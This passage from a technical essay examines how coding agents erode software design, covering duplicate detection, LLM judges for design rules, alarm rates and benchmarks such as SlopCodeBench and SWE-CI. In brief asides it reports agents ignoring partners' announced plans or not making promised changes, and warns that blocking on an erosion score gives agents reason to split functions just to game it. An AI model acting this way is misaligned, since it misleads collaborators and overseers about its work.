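Each of these methods has a weakness, but checking one pull request is much easier than finding all the clones in a system. A codebase with 10,000 functions has about 50 million pairs of functions. If an agent adds three functions, only about 30,000 pairs include a new one, and a search through stored embeddings can quickly narrow those down to a few.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, built most of such a search. Their program takes all the functions that existed before the change, computes an embedding for each, and finds the closest match for every new function. It leaves out functions that the change only moved or renamed. A practical check could extend this as follows:

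1. List the functions that the pull request adds, without the moved and renamed ones.
2. For each, find the five or so existing functions with the nearest embeddings, whatever their similarity score.
3. Have a language model or a reviewer drop those that clearly serve another purpose.
4. Run the new function and each remaining candidate on the same inputs, and compare the results.

Taking the nearest few avoids the need for a universal threshold. The last step can catch the version of the shop's formatter that token methods miss:

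| Input | `format_price` | `price_label`, working on text |
|---|---|---|
| 1250 | €12.50 | €12.50 |
| 5 | €0.05 | €0.05 |
| 0 | €0.00 | €0.00 |
| −5 | €-0.05 | €-.05 |

The functions agree on every ordinary price but differ on a refund of five cents, where the agent's version has a bug. A check that flagged only functions with identical results for every input would miss this duplicate because of the bug. The check should instead report that the two agree on most inputs and show where they differ. The existing function's unit tests are a good source of inputs because somebody has already chosen them to cover unusual cases.

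Matching outputs don't prove that two functions are duplicates either. The kilogram formatter and a formatter for kilometres might match on every input if both return a bare number. Functions are also harder to run and compare when they take different arguments, write to the database or depend on the time. An agent can write an adapter that converts the arguments, and the shop can run database code on a scratch copy, but for some functions the reviewer will have to read the code and judge.

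The check finds a duplicate only if the original is in the code it searches. If the shop uses a library to format prices, the search has to include that library's functions too.

### Agents working in parallel

If several agents work at the same time, the original component may not exist yet when the check runs. Suppose the shop has no price formatter. One agent builds the product page while another writes the invoice email, both starting from the same version of the code. Each agent needs a formatter and writes one in a different file, so the version control system merges both changes without a conflict. A check that compares each change with the version its agent started from misses the duplication, because that version contains neither formatter.

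*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, each starting every session in a fresh container with no memory of earlier work. An agent claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, which stopped other agents from choosing it. Two agents could still write the same helper function for different tasks. Carlini noticed that code written by language models often re-implements existing functionality, and gave one agent the job of merging duplicates.

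Letting agents communicate improved their joint work only slightly in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). Two agents received separate requirements for the same code, and their changes had to work together. With all seven combinations of agent and model, a single agent that received both agents' requirements succeeded more often than the pair. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 often discussed the right topics but communicated poorly or failed to act on what they had discussed. *AECP* (2026) cites similar findings from another benchmark, CooperBench, where some agents ignored their partners' announced plans and others did not make promised changes. These benchmarks measure whether the combined code works, not whether it contains duplicates, but an agent that ignores its partner's plan to write a formatter will probably write its own.

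Agents did better when they worked in sequence or agreed on who owned what, though the researchers consider neither feasible for large-scale development. An easier precaution is to repeat the duplicate check just before each merge, against all code merged into main since the first check. The check can also compare the new functions in all open pull requests with one another, which finds the second formatter before anybody builds on it.

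### How much agents duplicate

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real repositories, found less duplication in AI-written code than in human code. The researchers searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched this code with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the first visible use of AI there. Duplicated lines made up 27.6% of the human code and 14.3% of the AI code. Nearly all the difference came from copies in separate files, and the difference remained when they used only one human match for each piece of AI code.

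This result is weak evidence about the shop's problem. Mao and colleagues measured duplication with jscpd, which looks for copied text and would miss a duplicate function written differently. People copy and paste, while a language model usually writes code afresh, so jscpd will make the model look better. Most of the code also came from people who used a chatbot and said so in a comment, and they may well have checked and adapted it. Agents that edit a repository on their own may behave differently.

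Huang and colleagues looked for functions with similar meaning instead and got the opposite result. In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, they gave each pull request the similarity score of its most redundant new function. The average was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's. The evidence is weak because it comes from one project and nobody confirmed that the matching functions did the same thing. Pull requests that add more functions also tend to score higher, since only the highest-scoring function counts, and Huang and colleagues describe no correction for this. They also found that reviewers' comments were, if anything, less negative on agents' pull requests than on people's, which suggests that reviewers don't notice the redundancy or don't mind it.

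The best evidence is the experiment by Ma and colleagues, because they knew in advance which functions an agent could reuse. Their benchmark has 75 chains of five tasks in five Python libraries. Each task has a reference solution that calls certain functions from the library and from earlier tasks. They recorded whether the agent opened each of these functions and whether its code called it. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each with two agent programs.

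Even the best combination failed to call 24% of the library functions and 14% of its own earlier ones. Agents often missed library functions because they never opened them. The average share they opened fell from 84% in the first task to 35% in the fifth. They nearly always opened their own earlier functions, but the share they called fell from 84% in the second task to 69% in the fifth.

A good solution may not need a particular existing function, so failing to call it isn't always duplication. Ma and colleagues therefore also counted re-implementations. If an existing function calls at least three others, and the agent's code calls at least 80% of those but not the function itself, the agent has probably rebuilt it. This check needs no language model and would be easy to run on pull requests, though it can't catch copies of small functions like the price formatter.

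By this measure, 14% of chains contained a re-implementation after the first task and 51% after the fifth, while the share of tests that the agents passed barely changed. The rise does not in itself mean that agents got worse. The count is cumulative, and if every task carried the same 13.8% chance of a re-implementation, independently of the others, then

> 1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ = 0.52

or 52% of chains would contain one by the end. What did get worse is the agents' use of their own earlier code. Ma and colleagues also cite SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, for a similar growth in redundancy.

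The most useful result for a maintainer is that the agent reused more of its earlier functions when the task text described them. Ma and colleagues compared three versions of the text with Qwen3.7-plus. The agent reused 30% of its own relevant functions when the text did not mention earlier work, and 68% when it listed their names, arguments and behaviour. With the full source code, the agent reused only 29%, and by the last task 95% of chains contained a re-implementation. The version with the list also encouraged reuse, while the version with the source code did not, so the wording may account for part of the difference.

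When the agent had a list of library functions, it explored less and reused fewer of the functions the list left out (51%, compared with 59% without the list). The shop's owners could generate a list of shared helper functions from the code, but they would have to keep it complete.

All of this evidence comes from open-source code. For old private systems, the only figures come from DesignVerse, a vendor that sells a system for supplying coding agents with company information. *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports DesignVerse's test on 15 codebases, mostly in Ada, C++ or Cobol. Two widely used agents chose in-house components 55 to 59% of the time. DesignVerse benefits from a low figure, and the failures it counted include cases where an agent picked a public library, which duplicates a component without adding a copy of it to the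 code.

### Whether clones do harm

Juergens and colleagues studied how often people change one copy of a piece of code and forget the other, in three systems written in C#, one in Cobol and one in Java. They searched for groups of similar code and showed the developers every group whose copies differed, except in the Cobol system, where they used a sample. The copies differed in about half of all the groups. The developers said 28% of these differences were unintentional, and about half of those were faults.

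That made 107 faults in programs already in use. Seventeen could crash the program or lose data, and 44 caused other errors visible to users. In one case, someone had added a check for missing data to one copy but not the other. The Cobol system had far fewer unintentional differences, perhaps because its developers routinely searched for copies before changing anything.

A later case study supports that explanation. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) examined three Java systems at one company and found faults in 17% of Type 3 clones. But the developers had changed most of these clones together and fixed half of the faults consistently across the copies. The link between clones and faults was weak, possibly because the developers of two of the systems seem to have known about the clones.

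Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, go further and argue that copying code is often good design. When Linux developers needed a driver for new hardware, they sometimes copied the driver for a similar device and adapted it. A shared driver would have been harder to write, and every change to it would have required testing on old hardware that few people still had. Banks also copy code so that a change to one copy can't break the others. Kapser and Godfrey judged that up to 71% of the clones in the open-source Apache web server and Gnumeric spreadsheet helped maintenance, though that figure rests on their own reading of the code and the developers' motives. In a 2021 article, *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, they recommend considering the developer's intent, the likely risk and the ways to reduce it before removing a clone.

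The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the faults that Juergens and colleagues found came from unintended differences between clones, while the clones that Kapser and Godfrey defend are mostly deliberate. The shop's second formatter is closer to the unintended cases, since nobody decided that the product page needed its own. The person who later adds tax to prices will not know that it exists, and a search for copied code won't find it if the agent's rewrite shares little text with the original.

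If the owners do want two formatters, perhaps because invoices must keep the old format when the pages change, each should have a comment that names the other. The Linux developers added such comments when they copied drivers, so that anyone who fixed a bug in one file could find the others.

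## Judging rules that no program can check

Suppose the shop's owners reject the cache because `web` must not use `data`. The agent then moves the cache to `service` and calls the existing price formatter. Since `service` may use `data`, the check on permitted pairs now passes, and so does the search for duplicates. But when a product is missing from the cache, the new code still opens the raw connection, so the read isn't logged.

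The owners can catch this version if they have also banned importing the raw connection. But someone first has to notice that a rule about logging can be enforced through a rule about imports. Many design rules can't be turned into something a program can check, because whether a change breaks them depends on what the code is for.

### Changing the design to make a rule checkable

Changing the design is worth trying before asking anyone to judge. The owners could make the raw connection private to `data`. In many languages, code outside `data` that used it would then fail to compile. Python has only a naming convention for marking code as private, so the shop would still need its import check.

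Better still, the owners could put the call to `audit` inside the connection. Every read through it would then create an audit entry, whoever wrote the code, and one unit test of the connection would cover them all. The shop would only have to stop other modules from using the database driver directly.

Both changes apply information hiding, the principle David Parnas set out in 1972 that each module should hide the decisions other modules should not rely on. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) still counts it among the main defences against uncontrolled complexity, and warns that AI-generated code does not automatically respect hidden decisions.

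Rules about responsibility are harder to convert into automatic checks. The owners want all business logic in `service`. Suppose an agent has to show regular customers a lower price, and adds a line to `web/product_page` that takes 5% off for anyone with ten orders. The line imports nothing forbidden and repeats no existing function. It belongs in `service` because it decides what a customer pays, but an import check can't detect that. The owners could make `service` return prices as formatted text, so that `web` has no number to discount, but `web` could still decide who sees a special offer.

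A change can also obey a rule and defeat its purpose. Suppose the log is meant to show the owners which employees have looked at a customer's address. If an agent caches addresses on top of the query functions, only the first view of an address leaves an entry. The system still logs every database read, but the owners can no longer use the log to find everyone who has looked at the address.

### Setting up a language model as a judge

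For rules like these, a team can use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a change satisfies a stated rule. Yu and colleagues built one for SWE-SHIELD, their benchmark of constraints from code reviews. Its prompt contains the issue, the patch and the constraint, with its acceptable solutions and their conditions. The judge then works as follows:

1. The model decides whether the condition for each solution fits this patch.
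2. If it does, the model decides whether the patch adopts the solution or contradicts it. The verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or, if the condition doesn't fit, "neutral".
3. The model returns the verdict in a fixed format, with its reasoning and a confidence score.
4. Three different models do this separately. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" needs at least two votes, and anything else counts as neutral.

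The shop's rule about business logic might look like this:

> Code that decides what a customer pays belongs in `service`. This rule applies when a change adds or edits a calculation or condition that involves prices, discounts or tax. Code in `web` may format an amount that `service` has already worked out.

With the condition, the judge doesn't have to relate every change to the rule, and the exception prevents the most likely false alarm. The judge also needs some code from outside the diff. To decide whether the second cache breaks the logging rule, it needs the code showing that the raw connection writes no log entry, which is in a file that hasn't changed. A program can use the dependency graph to find and add the functions that the new code calls and those that call it.

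If SWE-SHIELD's three models give three different verdicts, its voting method returns neutral, the same result as when the rule being judged doesn't apply. This is a drawback in everyday use, and a team should send such cases to a person.

### What 80.8% agreement leaves uncertain

Two experienced developers checked the judge's verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them. That is respectable for rules this vague, but the figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed violations. On average, the judge found violations in about 40 of every 100 patches, and the developers would disagree with about 19 of those 100 verdicts. Depending on how many of the 19 were false alarms, between 21 and 40 of the reported violations would be real.

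Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the developers each give the three verdicts about 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, they would agree by chance about 36% of the time. Agreement of 80.8% would then give a kappa of about 0.70, so the published kappa is probably for a different comparison, perhaps the one between the two developers.

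Another reassuring number is that at least two of the three models agreed in 95% of cases. But three models that picked verdicts at random would manage this fairly often too:

> 1 − 3!/3³ = 0.78

Judging was also easier in the benchmark than it would be in live use. Annotators had already removed 27% of the proposed links between constraints and issues, mostly because the rules were irrelevant or too vague. A team that runs a judge on every pull request has to do this selection automatically or write its rules more carefully. Yu and colleagues suggest that static checkers written with a model's help could supplement the judge for some constraints.

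### Decisions that the code cannot settle

Su and colleagues tested four small open models on 980 architectural decision records from 109 GitHub projects. For each decision, a search picked the five pieces of code closest to it in meaning. The models then judged whether that code complied with the decision, did not comply, or was not enough to tell. The researchers checked 305 cases by hand.

The models were right in 83 to 91% of these cases. The best of them, Marco-o1, caught 88% of the cases of non-compliance, and 93% of those it reported were real. It recognised only 69% of the decisions that could not be judged from the code, such as those about costs or working methods. The published rates imply that it gave 27 wrong answers, and that about 20 of these were false reports of compliance, which people are unlikely to notice until the design fails.

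At least one model went wrong in 92 of the cases. Of these, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, 24 concerned broad principles, and 16 concerned interactions between modules. The deployment errors may partly reflect the set-up, since the researchers collected only source files in languages such as Python and Java, and deployment settings are often kept in other kinds of files.

The researchers judged compliance from the same five pieces of code as the models, so the accuracy figures measure how well a model reads the code it gets, but give little evidence of whether the whole project follows the decision. The models also had to report non-compliance if the five pieces contained no trace of the decision. The study treated proposed decisions as accepted ones, so some "violations" may be plans that nobody has carried out yet.

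A search by meaning would probably fail for the shop's logging rule. It would find the query functions, which mention logging and obey the rule, but miss the cache in `service`, which breaks the rule because it contains nothing about logging. It is safer to have a program list every place that uses the raw connection and ask the judge about each one.

### Narrow questions work better than open ones

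A team without written rules might ask a model to look for bad design. In *Beyond Strict Rules*, Souza, Santana and colleagues (2026) tried this with code smells, which are signs of possible design problems. They had four models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama-3.3, look for nine smells in 268 candidates from 30 Java projects. They also combined the four models with two conventional tools in a vote that reported a smell if at least three of the six did. They judged the results against the average rating by at least two of 76 final-year students.

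The table gives F1 scores for five of the smells. The last column, calculated from the students' ratings, gives the scores of a program that flags every candidate.

| Smell | Meaning | Best model | Vote | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | holds data and does little else | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Large Class | too long, or too many jobs | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Long Method | too long, or too many jobs | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
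| Shotgun Surgery | one change forces many small ones elsewhere | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest | ignores most of what it inherits | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Flagging every candidate scores well because the students saw a smell in 59% of them. The best model clearly beat this baseline for Data Class and Large Class, and narrowly beat it for Intensive Coupling, which is not shown. Shotgun Surgery is the smell most like the shop's problems, since the evidence for it lies in other modules. The models received only the class in question, so they could hardly have detected this smell.

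Souza and colleagues say that the vote found more of the real smells. That is doubtful, because their results for single models seem to have precision and recall swapped. As printed, GPT-5 mini's figures for one smell would require it to have flagged more than 100 candidates, when there were only 29.

A study of cohesion and coupling shows how much the question matters. Cohesion is how closely the parts of one module belong together, and coupling is how strongly modules depend on one another. Saad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, planted flaws in code from 210 Java projects, so they knew the right answers. To create tight coupling, they made a class build a specific component itself when it had previously accepted any component of the right kind. They then asked about the flaw in three ways:

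| Question | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini-2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Are these two classes tightly coupled? | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Which classes is this one tightly coupled to? | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Which pairs here are tightly coupled? | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Adding unrelated classes made the open question even harder. When nine in ten classes were unrelated, the largest of three DeepSeek-R1 models had an F1 score of 0.27, down from 0.59, and its written reasoning mentioned only about 61% of the classes. Part of that drop is probably due to flaws being rarer, which lowers F1 even if a model's error rates stay the same.

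Seven developers and researchers did a sample of the same tasks. They matched the best models on named pairs of classes and did better than the models when given no hints. Even so, they scored only 0.48 on the hardest coupling task, compared with 0.38 for the best model. Seven people are too few to measure the gap precisely.

All these models are small or no longer current, and stronger ones may do better on open questions. But asking a narrow question takes almost no effort. "Does this function read the database without calling `audit`?" is a better prompt than "Does this change have design problems?"

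### How many alarms would be right

Saad and colleagues planted the flaws they tested, and more than half of the candidates in the smell study were actual smells. Violations are rarer in normal pull requests, so an alarm there is less likely to be correct.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes break a rule. A judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its 170 alarms are right. In general,

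> share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of changes that break the rule, *s* the share of violations that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good changes that it flags. With the same judge and rarer violations, the result gets much worse:

| Violations per 1,000 changes | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
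| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 99.8 | 1.6% |

The rate in the last row is plausible. Ghimire and Damian checked 7,480 commits against written import rules and found that 14 added a violation, which is about the same rate. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for rules that need judgement. It may well be higher, since no automatic check discourages people from breaking them.

False alarms also accumulate when a project has many rules. If a judge checks 20 rules and wrongly flags 1% of good changes on each, and these errors are independent, then about 18% of good changes (1 − 0.99²⁰) get at least one false alarm.

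Voting can help a lot in theory. If three judges with the original error rates made mistakes independently, and an alarm needed two votes, they would catch 90 of the 100 violations and raise only 25 false alarms, so 78% of the alarms would be right. But models tend to make the same mistakes. In the study by Su and colleagues, the answers of Marco-o1 and Qwen3 overlapped by 94%, so a second vote from a model that similar adds little.

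With error rates like these, a judge should warn rather than block. Blocking would hold up 90 good changes to stop 80 bad ones, and an agent told to fix a good change may make it worse. The same judge is quite useful as a filter, because a person who reads the 170 flagged changes finds 80 of the 100 violations, and only 2.4% of the 830 unflagged changes break the rule. ContextCov likewise warns instead of blocking when a model has made the judgement.

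A team can let a judge block changes under a particular rule once it has tested the judge on past changes that people have carefully confirmed as good, and on copies of them with a violation added, and found it accurate. The sample has to be large. If a judge raises no false alarms on 100 good changes, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which is too high for a rule that people seldom break.

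### What people can see in a diff

Somebody still has to decide whether each warning is right, and human reviewers also have trouble judging design from a diff. *The Impact of Code Review on Architectural Changes* examined 18,400 reviews in seven open-source systems, 4,171 of which involved changes that altered measures of the system's architecture. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), only 31% of the examined reviews with a noticeable effect on the architecture contained any discussion of it. Reviewers didn't necessarily overlook the effect in the other 69%, since some changes need no comment. Cohesion and coupling tended to improve more when people discussed the effect.

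Reviewers find some of these faults. *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022) examined 21,274 review comments from two OpenStack projects and found 502 about erosion. The most common subjects were violations of the architecture, duplicate functionality and cyclic dependencies, and developers fixed most of the problems that reviewers raised. So an experienced reviewer can notice a second price formatter, but the study could not measure how many such faults reviewers missed.

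A diff also gives a poor idea of how far a change reaches. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a one-line edit to a default timeout or a data format can affect many modules, and proposes an agent that traces those modules and adds them to the review. For the shop's cache, the most useful addition would be the query function that already fetches the same product, because the reviewer could compare the two and notice the missing log call.

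Choosing the right reviewer may matter as much. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for Architecture Violations* (2023) suggests a final check by people who know about such violations, and looks for these reviewers by comparing past review comments and file paths with the new change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that design documents, decision records and separate architecture reviews protect a system's structure better than reading each diff. It also argues that agents should take over ordinary review, but concedes that they may not understand a system's architecture well enough. Replacing a person who reads only the diff with a model that gets only the diff doesn't solve this problem, because both have the same blind spots.

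Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. METR's maintainers accepted only about two thirds of the human changes that their projects had merged years earlier. If two competent reviewers often disagree about a rule, the team should rewrite the rule before concluding that the judge is at fault.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

A judge and a reviewer both need something to compare the change with, but agents also make choices that no rule covers. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding agents pick frameworks, databases and ways of connecting services within seconds, bundle these choices, and leave no record of the reasons. The paper traces the choices to five sources: the model selected, how the agent divides its work, its default settings, the templates it starts from, and the protocols it uses to connect to other services.

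Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. The prompt that asked for answers from a list of common questions produced 141 lines of code in two files. Asking for structured output produced 472 lines in four files, and giving the chatbot tools produced 827 lines in six, including a database. Much of this difference is unsurprising because the prompts asked for different abilities. The researchers call the exercise an illustration, not experimental proof.

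In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the same sixty change requests under different instructions, ten times each, in two versions of one application. The total complexity of the finished code varied by at most 20%, but the instructions strongly affected how the code was arranged in the version built with the Spring framework. They barely affected the arrangement in the other version, built with OfficeFloor. Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, so the comparison between frameworks needs independent confirmation, but the effect on the Spring version supports Konrad and colleagues' point.

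In another condition, a second model gave free-form feedback on the cohesion of each change, without a written rule. The agent acted on this feedback and gathered the OfficeFloor code into fewer places, which none of the instructions had led it to do. An AI reviewer without a rule can therefore make architectural decisions that somebody also has to review.

A program can't judge such decisions, but it can often detect that an agent has made one. Konrad and colleagues give "no new database dependencies without review" as an example of a rule to check automatically. Similar rules can cover a new library, a new outside service or a new top-level folder. Suppose the agent had built the shop's cache with Redis, a separate program for storing data in memory. The change might not break any existing rule, but the owners would have another server to run and protect. A check that detects the new library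 can hold the change until a person has approved it and recorded the reason. The next agent or judge can then use that record.

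## Measuring erosion over many changes

All of the checks so far look at one change at a time, and a team will usually allow each change some slack. Copying a few lines is often harmless, so the shop's owners might let a change add up to 1% to the amount of duplicated code. But the next change starts from the new, larger amount. After 40 changes that each use the full allowance, the shop has

> 1.01⁴⁰ = 1.49

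times as much duplicated code as before. That is an increase of 49%, and every change passed.

Agents can make 40 changes quickly. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes DocAble, a 20-week project in which six to eight agents worked in parallel and made about 200 commits a day. No single engineer could review that many, and quality fell as the system grew.

A stricter limit on each change doesn't solve the problem. To keep the total increase below 5% over 40 changes, each change could add only

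> 1.05^(1/40) − 1 = 0.0012

or 0.12%. If the shop has 1,000 duplicated lines, that is about one line per change, and the limit would block a lot of reasonable work.

### Limits on the trend

The remedy is to measure the whole system at intervals and limit how much the total can change. The shop could keep its 1% limit for single changes and, after every 40 changes, also run one of the clone detectors described earlier to count the duplicated lines in the main code. If the count has risen by more than 5% since the start of the quarter, a person would have to approve any change that adds more duplication until somebody removes some of the existing duplication.

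The starting point has to stay fixed. If the program compared each week with the week before, a rise of 1% a week would always pass, even though it would add up to 68% in a year. The owners may accept the growth and choose a new starting point, but a person should make that decision and record the reason, as with a baseline.

A simple ceiling, such as "at most 5% of all lines may be duplicates", is easier to set up but works less well. It gives no warning until the code reaches it, and then it blocks whichever change comes next, even one that adds only a few lines.

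Trend limits suit quantities that are harmless in small amounts, such as duplication, complexity or the number of dependencies between modules, but not invariants such as the logging rule.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how code changes when an agent keeps building on its own work. The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends that program to meet a new specification at each later one. Every checkpoint starts in a fresh session without the earlier conversation, so only the files carry over.

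One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python and looks for exact text or simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by the structure of the code, the fourth can also fix what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second and again for the fifth.

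The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the tests are hidden. The agent therefore makes its own design decisions and must build its later changes on them.

Orlanski and colleagues track two measures. The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in a function, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. Each function *f* gets a mass:

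> mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

> erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10 / total mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| second | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| third | 2 | 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Only the first function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/148, or 81%. If someone splits it into two functions of complexity 6, removing an unnecessary condition in the process, no function is above 10 and erosion falls to 0%. The score is the same whether the new functions do separate jobs, which makes the code better, or the original was just cut in the middle, which leaves it as hard to follow as before.

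The threshold can also exaggerate a small change. If the first function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0%, and adding one `if` would raise it to 110/138, or 80%.

The benchmark's agents never saw their scores, so they had no reason to split functions just to improve those scores. A team that blocks changes based on this score gives its agents that reason, so it should also check the complexity of the largest functions and the total complexity.

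Structural erosion is measured without comparing the code to an intended design, so despite its name, it is not architecture erosion. The shop's cache would barely change it, because the new functions are short and simple.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are clones or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 cloned lines and 30 wasteful ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60/200, or 30%.

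### What SlopCodeBench found

None of the 15 models, each running in a coding agent, solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This figure includes the tests from all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without those older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. A program with more features will have more such functions, but their share of the complexity also grew. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled each of seven command-line options with a nearly identical pair of branches, and the agent never wrote a shared helper.

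Almost all of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%. The density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%, so a team that tracked only those patterns would have seen almost no change.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits from each project's history:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
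| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in erosion level is large regardless of how popular the human projects are. Erosion averaged 0.33 in hobby projects and 0.37 in the best-known ones.

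The difference in speed is harder to interpret because a step means something different for agents than for human projects. For agents, a step is a checkpoint, which adds a major feature to a small program. Even late in a problem, the number of lines the agents changed was about 30% of the program's length. For human projects, a step is the gap between two sampled commits, often in a much larger codebase, where percentages change slowly. So the result doesn't show that an agent would erode a mature project five times as fast as its developers do. The table also shows that human code usually gets more verbose over time, so some upward trend is normal.

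Orlanski and colleagues then tried two prompts on three models. One listed habits to avoid, including oversized functions, heavy nesting and trivial wrappers. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then improve its quality. Average erosion was:

| Model | Plain prompt | List of habits | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
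| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The list of habits reduced erosion by 34 to 57% and verbosity by roughly a third. But the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, at about the same rate as without the list. Only GPT-5.4 with the list produced code that was better at the end than at the start. The agents received the instructions again at every checkpoint, so forgetting them can't explain the decline.

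The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% on average, and the agents usually passed fewer checkpoints. With the list of habits, the share of checkpoints GPT-5.5 passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

A better starting level still helps considerably. Orlanski and colleagues report an average decline of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, so GPT-5.5's improvement of 28 points would make up for about 20 checkpoints. But a prompt that improves the starting level without changing the rate of decline only delays when the code reaches any given limit, so the team still has to watch the trend.

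### Regressions over long histories

In SlopCodeBench, the agents start with an empty folder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents an existing project and has them carry it through months' worth of development. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project, and the agents have to make it pass the tests of a later version. On average, 233 days and 71 commits separate the two versions.

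The work proceeds in up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent edits the code to meet them. Chen and colleagues counted regressions, which are tests that passed before a change and fail after it.

Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. A small risk in each round is enough to produce rates this low. If an agent had an independent 7% chance of causing a regression in each round, it would complete 20 rounds without one only 23% of the time.

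Chen and colleagues did not let the agents run any tests, which makes regressions more likely than in normal work. An agent that can run the test suite would notice many of these regressions and fix them before submitting its change. The result is therefore better evidence of how often an agent's edits break existing behaviour than of how often broken code reaches a project.

Chen and colleagues also found that regressions became more common in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

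To reward agents whose early decisions make later work easier, the benchmark gives later rounds more weight. If *a*ᵢ is the progress towards the target after round *i*, the score is

> score = Σ γⁱ*a*ᵢ / Σ γⁱ

with γ at least 1. Suppose one agent reaches 60% in the first round and stays there for two more, while another reaches 20%, 60% and 100%. With γ = 1, both score 60%. With γ = 2, the second scores 77%. However, agents tend to meet the easy requirements first, so slow progress in later rounds can also mean that the remaining work is hard, not that the early design was bad.

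Chen and colleagues compared agents' code with the human version on tasks the agents completed. Code from 15 of the 20 models followed Python's style conventions better than the human code did, but code from all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, a score that combines complexity with other measures. A trend line based on style warnings could therefore show no problem while the structure gets worse.

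### Structural loss within a single task

Something similar may happen within a single task when an agent edits, runs the code and edits again. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two versions of 489 real issues. In the isolated version, the project was ready to run and the agent only had to write the fix. In the full version, the agent had to install the project, write the fix and write tests for it in one session.

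A language model scored each fix twice, once for how it ran and once for the code itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score for how the fixes ran rose from 57 in the isolated version to 90 in the full one, while the code score fell from 68 to 61. The code score fell for five of the six models and stayed the same for the sixth. Guan and colleagues think repeated patching made the fixes work better but damaged their structure. No model got a perfect result on all three parts in more than 14% of the issues.

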